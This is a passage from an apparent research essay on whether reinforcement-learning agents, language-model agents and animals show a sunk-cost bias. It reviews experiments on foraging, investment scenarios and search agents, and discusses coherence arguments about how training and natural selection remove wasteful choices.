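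With a fixed penalty per step, the number of steps already taken does not affect whether an agent should continue. With a squared penalty or a hard limit, an agent should quit more readily the more steps it has used. Under a hard limit, the computation already used is part of the agent's state because it determines how much remains. A one-time penalty for exceeding a threshold should make an agent less ready to quit once it has crossed the threshold, because further steps add no penalty. All these agents consider only future rewards and penalties, so a researcher needs to know how training penalized steps before calling an agent's sensitivity to past steps a sunk-cost effect.

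Some training rewards an agent only for finishing tasks and doesn't penalize the steps it takes. An agent trained this way gains nothing by quitting, but its tendency to persist shouldn't increase with the number of steps it has already taken.

Language models could also pick up the bias from people, because they first learn by predicting human writing. That writing is full of people who keep investing in a failing project because of what they have already put into it, but it also includes many textbooks that describe this as a mistake. A model might therefore show the bias when it plays a character in a story and avoid it when it answers what looks like an exam question.

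### Agents that learn by reinforcement

*The Courage to Stop* trained agents in mazes with long side branches that lead nowhere. The agents learned from a replay buffer, a store of their past experiences. In ordinary training, each episode (one attempt at the maze) runs to its end even if the agent is in a dead end it already knows. Agents trained this way spent much of their time in the side branches and scored only about 60 out of 100 as the mazes got longer. Agents that could abandon an episode and start again learned faster, and their scores barely fell.

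The flaw here is in how the agent collects data. Suppose it enters a blind alley with 100 steps left in the episode. It may correctly estimate that the alley is worth nothing, but it has no way to end the episode, so the buffer fills with 100 more records of a place it has already learned. The same thing would happen whether it had taken 5 steps to get there or 500, and an agent can't show a sunk-cost effect unless it has the option of stopping. The researchers' remedy is also forward-looking. It compares the reward the agent expects from now on with the median expectation at the same point in recent episodes, and it is usually slower to end the episode if the agent still has a lot to learn from its situation.

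Agents that forage in patches do have that option. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained 12 agents in a simulated world with two patches of reward. The reward fell by about 1 percent with each step an agent spent in a patch, and the patch's color showed how much was left. Entering one patch refilled the other. The marginal value theorem predicts longer stays when patches are farther apart, and the trained agents stayed about 10 steps longer for every extra meter. On average they left after 122 steps, about 16 steps later than the theorem's optimum, and the reward fell by another 15 percent during those extra steps.

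Discounting probably explains much of the delay. The training algorithm gave later rewards less weight, which made a full patch at the end of a 58-step trip less attractive. The theorem does not discount later rewards. Agents that discounted the future less left patches closer to the optimal time, and Wispinski and colleagues found that the agents were close to optimal when the optimum was calculated with discounting. A sunk-cost bias would not obviously produce this pattern.

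Their measure may slightly understate how long the agents overstayed, though. They calculated the best leaving time from the average reward each agent earned, and an agent that forages badly has a low average, which makes leaving late look more reasonable. The distance between patches also stayed the same throughout each episode, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the previous trip from that of the next.

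*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports similar overstaying in agents that learn a model of their surroundings and use it to choose actions. The researchers suggest that the agents may overstay because they have incomplete information, since they saw only part of their environment and the apples they collected grew back partly by chance.

### Language models and failing investments

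Most sunk-cost tests of language models use written scenarios from research on people. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini a version of Barry Staw's 1976 investment experiment. The model put $10 million into one of two company divisions, was told how the division had done, and then split another $20 million between the two. It gave the division it had chosen an average of $14.41 million after a good result and $4.65 million after a bad one. When a predecessor had made the first investment, the failing division got an average of $5.18 million. So o4-mini put slightly less into a failing division it had chosen than into one a predecessor had chosen, the reverse of what Staw found in people.

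That is evidence against self-justification, but weaker evidence about sunk costs, because the division had already received $10 million in both cases. A direct test would vary that amount and keep the division's prospects the same.

Two other versions of the experiment did seem to produce escalation. When two copies of the model discussed the decision, they escalated in 99.2 percent of trials as equals and 46.2 percent when one had the final say. However, the published figures conflict, so the result is hard to rely on until someone resolves this. The average share for the consumer products division is listed as 99.2 percent in one group and 46.2 percent in the other, but 48.7 percent overall. The groups were almost the same size, so the overall figure should be about 73 percent.

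In the other version, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than 20 years. The executive owned stock options tied to the division, feared losing the job, was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. The model gave the division 69 percent of a $50 million budget on average. Barkett and colleagues did not include an executive with the same options and worries but no history with the division, so they can't tell how much of this allocation came from past investment. The stock options alone give the executive a forward-looking reason to favor the division.

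Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on pairs of questions, one with a feature that tends to bias people and one without. They grouped sunk costs with three other biases: anchoring on an irrelevant number, neglecting base rates and preferring the status quo. For this group, answers on a 100-point scale shifted by an average of −4.3, −7.7 and −2.7 points in the three models. These averages don't show whether any model had a sunk-cost bias, because opposite shifts on different kinds of question can cancel out.

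Prompts meant to counter the biases lowered accuracy on this group of questions by about 4 points. Huang and colleagues also altered the models' internal activity, which reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 percent. But for this group, they found what to alter by using prompts about trusting similar past cases, so the method may have little effect on how a model treats past spending.

The clearest negative result comes from *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026). Bose asked gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, whether to continue a project, with or without a sentence about earlier investment. The 12 conditions varied the scenario (textbook or invented), whether the prompt named the psychology experiment, and the model's personality (agreeable, disagreeable or none), with 160 responses in each condition. The sentence about earlier investment had no effect in nine conditions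 and an effect of less than 2 percentage points in the other three, compared with around 35 points in people.

Part of the reason may be that the prompts described continuing as having poor prospects and abandoning the project as more cost-effective. A weak bias can easily go undetected when the answer is so obvious. With a λ of 0.1 and 15 already spent, the quitting penalty in Kleinberg and colleagues' model is 1.5, so it changes an agent's decision only when continuing is worse than quitting by less than that. If continuing is worse by 10, the agent quits, as an unbiased one would. Bose's result is still evidence against a bias as strong as the human one, if people would show their usual effect with the same wording.

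The model may also have recognized the test. In another of Bose's experiments, gpt-oss-120B was shown several others giving the same wrong answer about the length of a line. It gave that answer 83 percent of the time when the prompt called the experiment a replication of Solomon Asch's conformity study, but never when the prompt left the experiment unnamed. Naming the sunk-cost experiment had no comparable effect, possibly because writing about Asch mostly describes what people did, whereas writing about sunk costs also includes advice on what to do. The model also ignored past investment in invented scenarios that didn't name the experiment, so it didn't need the name, but it could have recognized the form of the problem.

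The assigned role might explain why o4-mini behaved so differently when it played the struggling executive. A prompt that describes someone with a reputation and money at stake may lead the model to write what such a person would do. Bose's one-sentence personalities gave the model no stake in the project and produced no sunk-cost effect. But the two studies used different models and scenarios, so this comparison is only suggestive.

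Bose tested sunk costs in only one model, with one textbook scenario and one invented scenario, but cites a study of eight models by Pagliaro that found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects. These results make it unlikely that language models generally copy the human bias when they answer questions about investments. A model that gives the right answer in a short scenario might still have trouble dropping its own plan halfway through a long job.

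### Persistence over many steps

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a fishing game that measures persistence over 300 rounds. In each round, the player is offered some crab, some octopus and some fish, and picks one to add to a net. A full net holds 33 and earns a point, but picking a different animal discards the net's contents. The amounts offered change gradually and sometimes suddenly, so emptying a half-full net and starting again is sometimes the better choice.

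The catch in the net brings the next point closer, so it is not simply a sunk cost. Suppose the net already has 20 crabs in it and each round offers 4 crabs or 6 fish. The player can fill the net with crab in 4 rounds or with fish in 6, so they should stick with crab. If the crab offer drops to 2, crab takes 7 rounds and the player should switch. The researchers calculated the value of switching by searching through possible future choices. They then found each player's indifference point, the value at which the player was as likely to switch as to stay. The ideal indifference point is 0, and a positive one means that the player stays too long.

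| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the table because it switched in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each. Centaur, a model trained on data from human psychology experiments, gave up too soon.

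Some models stay too long, and GPT-5 switched less readily than people did. But the indifference point measures only how far a player is from the ideal. A model could stay too long because it tends to repeat its last choice or underestimates how many rounds a net will take, even if what it has already caught doesn't affect its decision. It would help to know whether models become less likely to switch as the net fills when the benefit of switching is the same. Gemini's resemblance to people is also hard to interpret, because the human data were public and may have been in its training data.

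Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, came closer to separating the effect of past work from that of future prospects by assigning the past work themselves. Their agents had to answer a question by searching a small collection of fictional documents, where one chain of documents led to the answer and another led to a dead end. Before each agent started, Xiao and Yu gave it a made-up record of ten earlier searches, either along the dead end or through irrelevant documents. The two records were about equally long, and each agent then had 12 actions of its own, so the earlier searches didn't reduce its budget.

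The study measured whether the agent ever made a search that returned mostly documents from the useful chain. With no earlier record, all nine models always did. After the irrelevant record, eight still always did, and Qwen3-Next did in 87 percent of cases. After the dead-end record, Qwen3-Next's rate dropped to 23.5 percent, seven other models' rates fell by between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points, and MiniMax M2.5's rate didn't change.

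Because the experimenters assigned the histories, the attrition that complicates the mouse experiments can't explain these differences. But the histories also gave the agents different information. The dead-end searches supplied names to follow up, unlike the irrelevant ones, and the experimenters prompted agents to "continue your investigation from where you left off". An agent could keep pursuing the dead end because it took those names for good leads or because it was following instructions. Qwen3-Next's rate dropped sharply after only two dead-end searches, which fits a misleading lead better than a growing reluctance to waste work.

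Xiao and Yu also described the same earlier work either as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's, and found no reliable difference. This makes self-justification a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out a sunk-cost effect, since people sometimes persist because of a partner's effort too.

In a more exploratory version, the agents did the early work themselves. The search tool steered their first five searches toward the dead end and then returned to normal. Opus 5 reached a normal search in 199 of 200 runs and switched to the useful chain in 85 percent of those. Qwen3-Next reached one in only 25 runs and switched in 24. Most of Qwen3-Next's runs had ended before that point, so selection is again a problem, and the higher rate doesn't show that Qwen3-Next is better at changing course. This version also had no comparison group with a shorter history.

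Agents can also commit to a bad plan before they have spent anything on it. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could solve and removed the software tools that every successful attempt had used. They then asked nine models to judge whether each task was possible before starting. Depending on the model, agents went ahead with an average of 23.5 to 73.9 percent of the impossible tasks. Splitting the work between a planner and an executor lowered the average across models from 54.6 to 17.5 percent. A few of the decisions to go ahead may have been correct, since human checkers confirmed that about 94 percent of a sample of the tasks were impossible.

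Optimism about the work ahead can also keep an agent going. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models on four kinds of task, including software repairs and managing a warehouse. They then showed each model partial records of its own runs and asked how much more it would need to spend, or whether the task had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining spending more often than they overestimated it. In runs that ended in failure, the models still predicted that success was possible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget.

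If a reward is worth 9 units of effort and the remaining work will take 10, an agent that expects the work to take 7 will carry on. This can look like a sunk-cost effect, but the agent would make the same mistake if it had spent nothing. The models became more likely to call a failing task impossible near the end, after they had spent the most. A simple sunk-cost bias would have the opposite effect, although by then the models had also seen more signs of failure.

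Lin and colleagues calculate that stopping whenever a model called its task impossible would save 28 to 64 percent of the tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) used in failed runs, but would lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. So the models' judgments were useful for deciding when to stop. Extra training raised a small model's accuracy at judging whether it could finish a puzzle from 25.5 to about 90 percent, though the model remained much worse at predicting how many tokens it would need.

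Other failures come from habit or poor planning. *OdysseyArena* (2026) reports that agents settled too early on a poor strategy in 38 of 47 failures, and in 13 they kept repeating invalid actions despite clear feedback. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that agents reasoning one step at a time choose whatever looks best next and so make early commitments that are hard to undo. By the time such an agent could notice its mistake, the better options may be gone and carrying on may be the best choice left.

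### A test with assigned histories

Researchers can copy an artificial agent exactly, so they could run an experiment that is impossible with mice. They would give one copy a job of 15 steps and another a job of 25, with no way to quit at first. When the first had taken 5 steps and the second 15, each would have 10 left, and the researchers would then offer each a reward for stopping. The copies started out identical and neither could drop out early, so a difference in their choices couldn't come from selection. The researchers would have to make the copies before the work starts, because copies made at the moment of choice would share the same past.

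Varying the payment for quitting would avoid choices with obvious answers. Suppose finishing is worth 12 and both copies have 10 steps left at a cost of 1 each, so continuing is worth 2. A forward-looking agent should stop for any payment above 2. An agent that gives past costs a weight λ of 0.1 would want more than 2.5 after 5 steps and more than 3.5 after 15. Dividing the gap between those two payments by the 10 extra steps gives an estimate of λ. If the agent's choices vary at random and it quits about half the time, reliably detecting a 5-point difference in quitting rates takes about 1,600 runs for each history.

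In half the runs, a display would show that 10 steps remain, and in the other half the agent would have to guess. The experiment would use two groups of agents. In one group's training, a long effort usually meant that the end was near, and in the other's it usually meant that the task was hopeless. Without the display, the first group should require a higher payment to quit after 15 steps than after 5, and the second group should require a lower one. With the display, past steps should make no difference in either group. If each group kept its own pattern even with the display, it would be misapplying what it had learned about task lengths. If both groups required a higher payment after 15 steps even with the display, a general reluctance to abandon past work would be more likely.

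Both groups would need enough practice with the display and with long jobs for their value estimates to settle. Every agent should also have the same budget left when it makes its choice. Otherwise, an agent that had taken 15 steps might quit because its budget was running out.

Tests of language models need extra precautions because the models infer so much from their context. The work should be routine, such as copying rows of a table, so that a longer history contains no extra clues. The agent should do the work itself rather than be given a made-up record of it, partly because some models reject such records. Xiao and Yu had to leave Anthropic's Fable 5 out of their dead-end comparison because its safety filter blocked a made-up record. The prompt should state the remaining steps and the payment without hinting at which choice is better, and it shouldn't assign the model a character with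 something to lose.

Another group would also take 15 steps before choosing, but spend 10 of them on a different job. Their transcripts would be as long as those of the agents that spent all 15 steps on the job on offer, and both groups would have the same amount of work left. If the agents that spent all 15 steps on that job still quit only for a larger payment, neither transcript length nor the remaining budget could explain the difference.

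## Does strong selection produce forward-looking, coherent agents?

Until someone runs experiments like these, predictions about more capable agents depend largely on a general argument. Selection and training both remove behavior that wastes resources, so after enough of either, an agent should be coherent, meaning that its choices fit one stable utility function. If that function depends only on outcomes such as food, money or finished work, the agent will ignore sunk costs. Dawkins and Carlisle applied the same reasoning to a single bias in animals in their reply to Trivers.

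### The argument from waste

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2009) gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ever being better off by their own standards. Omohundro concludes that any agent that doesn't act as an expected-utility maximizer is open to losses of this kind. Competition in business and in nature removes only the weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting. Omohundro expects an AI that can rewrite itself to go further, looking for every weakness in its own choices and removing those that don't take too many resources to fix.

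Such losses can be harder to spot than those from a circular journey. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, describes Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. No single exchange rate fits her trades, because she gave 4 apples for each orange she received but got only 2 and 3 apples for the oranges she traded away. Her strategy is *dominated*, meaning that another available strategy does better in some respect she cares about and worse in none. Kleinberg and colleagues' biased agent also follows a dominated strategy when it keeps paying for a project that can no longer succeed.

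An agent doesn't need to know any of this mathematics to improve. Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* lists several ways the waste can disappear. Programmers can notice it and change the agent, reinforcement learning can make it less common, and natural selection can favor animals that avoid it. Perfect coherence would take too much computation, so Yudkowsky claims only that people won't be able to predict an advanced agent's wasteful mistakes. If a mistake is simple enough for people to foresee, the agent can probably foresee and remove it too. By that standard, the sunk-cost effect should be among the first mistakes to disappear, since textbooks have warned against it for decades. Yudkowsky allows exceptions, such as training that reliably misses one kind of mistake, or a mistake that wastes nothing.

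### What the theorems leave open

The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects that coherence alone predicts very little, because any behavior maximizes some utility function over histories. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that an agent's actual preferences matter, not only whether an observer could make sense of its behavior. Suppose a software assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. An observer could suppose that the assistant wanted exactly that series of deals. But if it only wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, both the assistant and whoever designed it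 have a reason to change its behavior.

Grace's reply works well for sunk costs when training defines success clearly. A developer who rewards finished tasks and penalizes every step has already decided which outcomes count. An agent that persists with hopeless tasks will score worse in that training, even if its persistence would be optimal under some other utility function.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes an earlier step in the argument. The theorems usually cited don't state that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Several of them assume that the agent's preferences are complete, which means that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. An agent might instead have no settled preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and might still have none if a dollar were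 added to the egg.

Such an agent could trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. Thornley's solution is a rule that the agent never picks an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that gave up the egg and the dollar for the album would therefore refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. An agent that received the album as a gift could accept that trade. The two agents choose differently only because of their pasts, and neither has wasted anything.

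This rule depends on what the agent turned down, not on how much it spent, so it isn't a sunk-cost effect. But it means selection against waste need not remove every influence of the past. An agent with no settled preference between two projects might reasonably stick with whichever it started, since switching back and forth would waste work on both. Thornley accepts that an agent still loses if it pays to end up back where it started, so the argument from waste rules out some behavior even if it doesn't show that agents must maximize expected utility.

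### Consistency, fitness and reasoning

In 2006 Kacelnik distinguished three meanings of "rational behavior." Economists usually mean that choices are consistent with one another. Biologists mean that behavior maximizes fitness, roughly the number of descendants an animal can expect. Philosophers and psychologists often mean that the behavior results from sound reasoning.

Consistent choices and reproductive success do not always go together. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, discuss Kacelnik, Schuck-Paim and Pompilio's example of animals that sometimes try a poorer source of food to check whether it has improved. Their choices can look inconsistent, although the habit helps them survive. Conversely, a bird that abandoned its chicks whenever it saw a predator would be consistent but might leave no descendants.

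The starlings that preferred colors they had worked harder for were also consistent, since their preferences formed an orderly ranking. A bird might rank a slow food source above a fast one because it was hungry when it learned about the slow one. A test for circular preferences would therefore miss the mistake, and we would have to measure how long the bird waits for its food to detect it. The birds need not have reasoned to form any of these preferences.

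### Starlings that seemed to break the rules

Economists expect a consistent chooser to keep the same preference between two options when a third, worse option becomes available. Biologists had reported that hummingbirds and other animals break this rule. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, suspected that the third option had changed how much the animals ate, and so how hungry they were when they chose.

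In one experiment, starlings chose between a large, slow meal and a small, quick one. Each bird was also trained with a third option, a decoy, which differed between the two treatments. Feeding opportunities were 60 seconds apart.

| Option | Units of food | Delay | Food per second of delay | Food per minute, including the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large meal | 5 | 10 seconds | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Small meal | 2 | 4 seconds | 0.5 | 1.9 |
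| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 seconds | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Tiny decoy | 1 | 4 seconds | 0.25 | 0.9 |

Both decoys gave half as much food per second of delay as the main options. But a bird trained with the slow decoy ate more overall than one trained with the tiny decoy.

The researchers first left out the decoys and used extra food to imitate the decoys' effect on how much the birds ate. When the birds ate less, they preferred the large meal more strongly. Six other starlings then trained with the decoys and no extra food. They also tended to prefer the large meal more strongly in the treatment where they ate less (p = 0.06), and the difference between treatments grew during each session, as expected if hunger was building up. Another six birds got extra food to make up for the difference in food between the decoys, and the researchers found no difference in their preference between treatments.

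Another comparison separates the effect of hunger from that of the decoy more directly. Within a treatment, a bird sometimes chose between just the two meals and sometimes had the decoy as a third option. Its hunger was about the same in both cases, and the decoy had no detectable effect on its preference between the meals. With six birds in a group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that hunger explains every inconsistency that biologists have reported, but they point out that in an earlier study of grey jays, the birds that took bigger risks for a large meal had previously collected about 25 raisins each, compared with about 62 for the others.

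This supports the coherence view, because choices that looked inconsistent fit a single utility function once the description of the bird's situation includes its energy reserves. The researchers tested this explanation separately by changing how much the birds ate with no decoy present, and the preference changed as predicted.

Preferences that animals learned in different states are harder to explain this way. Pompilio and Kacelnik's starlings preferred a slower food source they had encountered when hungry to a faster one they had encountered after eating, however hungry they were during the test. At the moment of choice, a bird has the same reserves whichever source it picks, so its present state can't explain why it favors the slower one. To make the choice coherent, we would have to treat food first encountered when hungry as a different outcome from the same food first encountered when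 full. That description would fit equally well if the birds had preferred the other source. The prediction that they would favor the source they encountered when hungry comes from a theory of how animals store values, and assuming that the birds are coherent doesn't help to make it.

### How strongly selection opposes the mistake

Whether selection should have removed this preference depends on how much it reduced the number of offspring the birds' ancestors had. Suppose a starling spends 30 seconds on each item of food and meets two items at once one time in a hundred. In a tenth of those cases, it picks the item that takes 5 seconds longer, because it learned about that food when hungry. It then loses 5 seconds for every 1,000 items, or about 0.017 percent of its foraging time. If its number of offspring falls by the same percentage, its lineage will take about 28,000 generations to shrink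 to a hundredth of the size of an initially equal lineage without the preference. In a population of a thousand breeding birds, luck could easily matter more than this disadvantage.

Staying too long is likely to be more harmful than preferring a color, because an animal that finds food one item at a time must repeatedly decide whether to continue. If the same starling wasted 5 seconds on one item in 20, it would lose about 0.8 percent of its foraging time, and its lineage would shrink to a hundredth of its rival's size in about 550 generations. A well-controlled experiment showing that mice are reluctant to leave because of the time they have already waited would therefore be stronger evidence against the selection argument than the starlings' color preference.

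Selection also can't correct one choice at a time. A starling inherits a way of learning that it uses for everything it eats, rather than a preference for red keys over green ones. Working out the benefit of each source afresh would avoid the mistake, but if this added even a hundredth of a second to each item, the bird would lose 10 seconds per 1,000 items to save 5. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, which applies only to mistakes that an agent can remove with little effort.

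Grace similarly concedes that people still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure toward coherence may exist but be too weak to remove a particular mistake.

### Natural selection compared with gradient training

Training an agent by reinforcement also removes mistakes in proportion to how common and costly they are. In a population of animals, let *p* be the share that make the better of two choices, *f* the number of times the choice comes up in a lifetime, and *d* the share of offspring an animal loses each time it chooses badly. If the behavior is heritable and the total loss is small, *p* rises in each generation by about

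*fd* × *p*(1 − *p*).

For an agent, let *p* be the probability that it makes the better choice, *f* the share of training episodes in which the choice comes up, and *d* the reward it loses by choosing badly. If a single adjustable number sets the odds of the choice, a simple policy-gradient method with learning rate α raises *p* on average by about

α*fd* × [*p*(1 − *p*)]²

at each update. In both cases, a choice that never comes up gets no correction, however costly the mistake would be. The squared term adds a difficulty for the agent. If it makes the better choice only 1 percent of the time, it learns over 600 times more slowly than if it makes it half the time, because it hardly ever finds out what would happen. For the animals, the same difference in *p* slows the change by a factor of about 25. An agent that almost never quits may therefore take a very long time to learn when it should.

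A developer can address this, though, by building thousands of tasks in which the agent has to decide whether to quit, and by making it try quitting. Starlings' ancestors had no such practice with colored keys. Training can also be more direct. An animal's number of offspring reflects all its choices and a great deal of luck, whereas a developer can score each attempt at a task separately. Gradient training can change the choice itself, while natural selection has to change how the animal learns, which then shapes the choice.

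Training and selection also favor different things. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* explains how behavior that looks irrational for an individual can make sense for a population. For example, insects that live for a year might lay their eggs either in a valley or on a hill. In three years out of four, each insect in the valley leaves three offspring and those on the hill leave none. In the other year the valley floods, and the numbers are reversed. An insect leaves more offspring on average in the valley, but a lineage that always uses the valley dies out in the first flood. Selection therefore favors lineages in which some insects make what looks like the worse choice. Training that maximizes average reward wouldn't produce that pattern, so some apparent errors in animals give no reason to expect the same errors in trained agents.

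All this suggests that trained agents will make fewer sunk-cost errors than animals, at least in situations that resemble their training. Agents can practice the relevant choice more often and with clearer feedback, and a developer who finds a mistake can add training tasks to correct it. An agent can also have an exact record of how much work remains, unlike a pigeon, which has to keep track of its own pecks.

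*Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues that no animal, humans included, is coherent in the strong sense assumed in many arguments about AI, and that deep learning is unlikely to produce agents that are. A comment on the post contrasts an agent that maximizes one utility function with one that relies on heuristics formed by past rewards and triggered by particular situations. An agent that relies on such heuristics could abandon a failing software repair at the right moment but persist too long with a failing negotiation if its training included many repairs and few negotiations.

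Some agents also learn after training, and they can have the same problem as the starlings. Suppose an agent keeps notes between jobs, and a search tool rescues one job when the budget has nearly run out. The agent writes that the tool is excellent. On a later job with plenty of money, it reads the note and picks that tool over a cheaper one that works just as well. The agent recorded how much the tool helped but not why. Scoring each job separately might never correct this, because the agent writes the note on one job and the harm occurs on another.

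Use in the real world might correct some of the mistakes that training misses. *Agency and Coherence* argues that the pressure against incoherence grows once other agents can exploit it, because without them the situations where incoherence does harm arise only by chance. A seller who learned that a purchasing agent hates to abandon a deal could offer a low first payment and then raise the price, as the casino does in Kleinberg and colleagues' example. The agent would then often face a choice that used to be rare, and its owner would have a reason to have it fixed. But this pressure, as Omohundro said of competition, works only on weaknesses that someone is exploiting. If an agent's reluctance to quit only wastes a little computing time on each job, it could last much longer.
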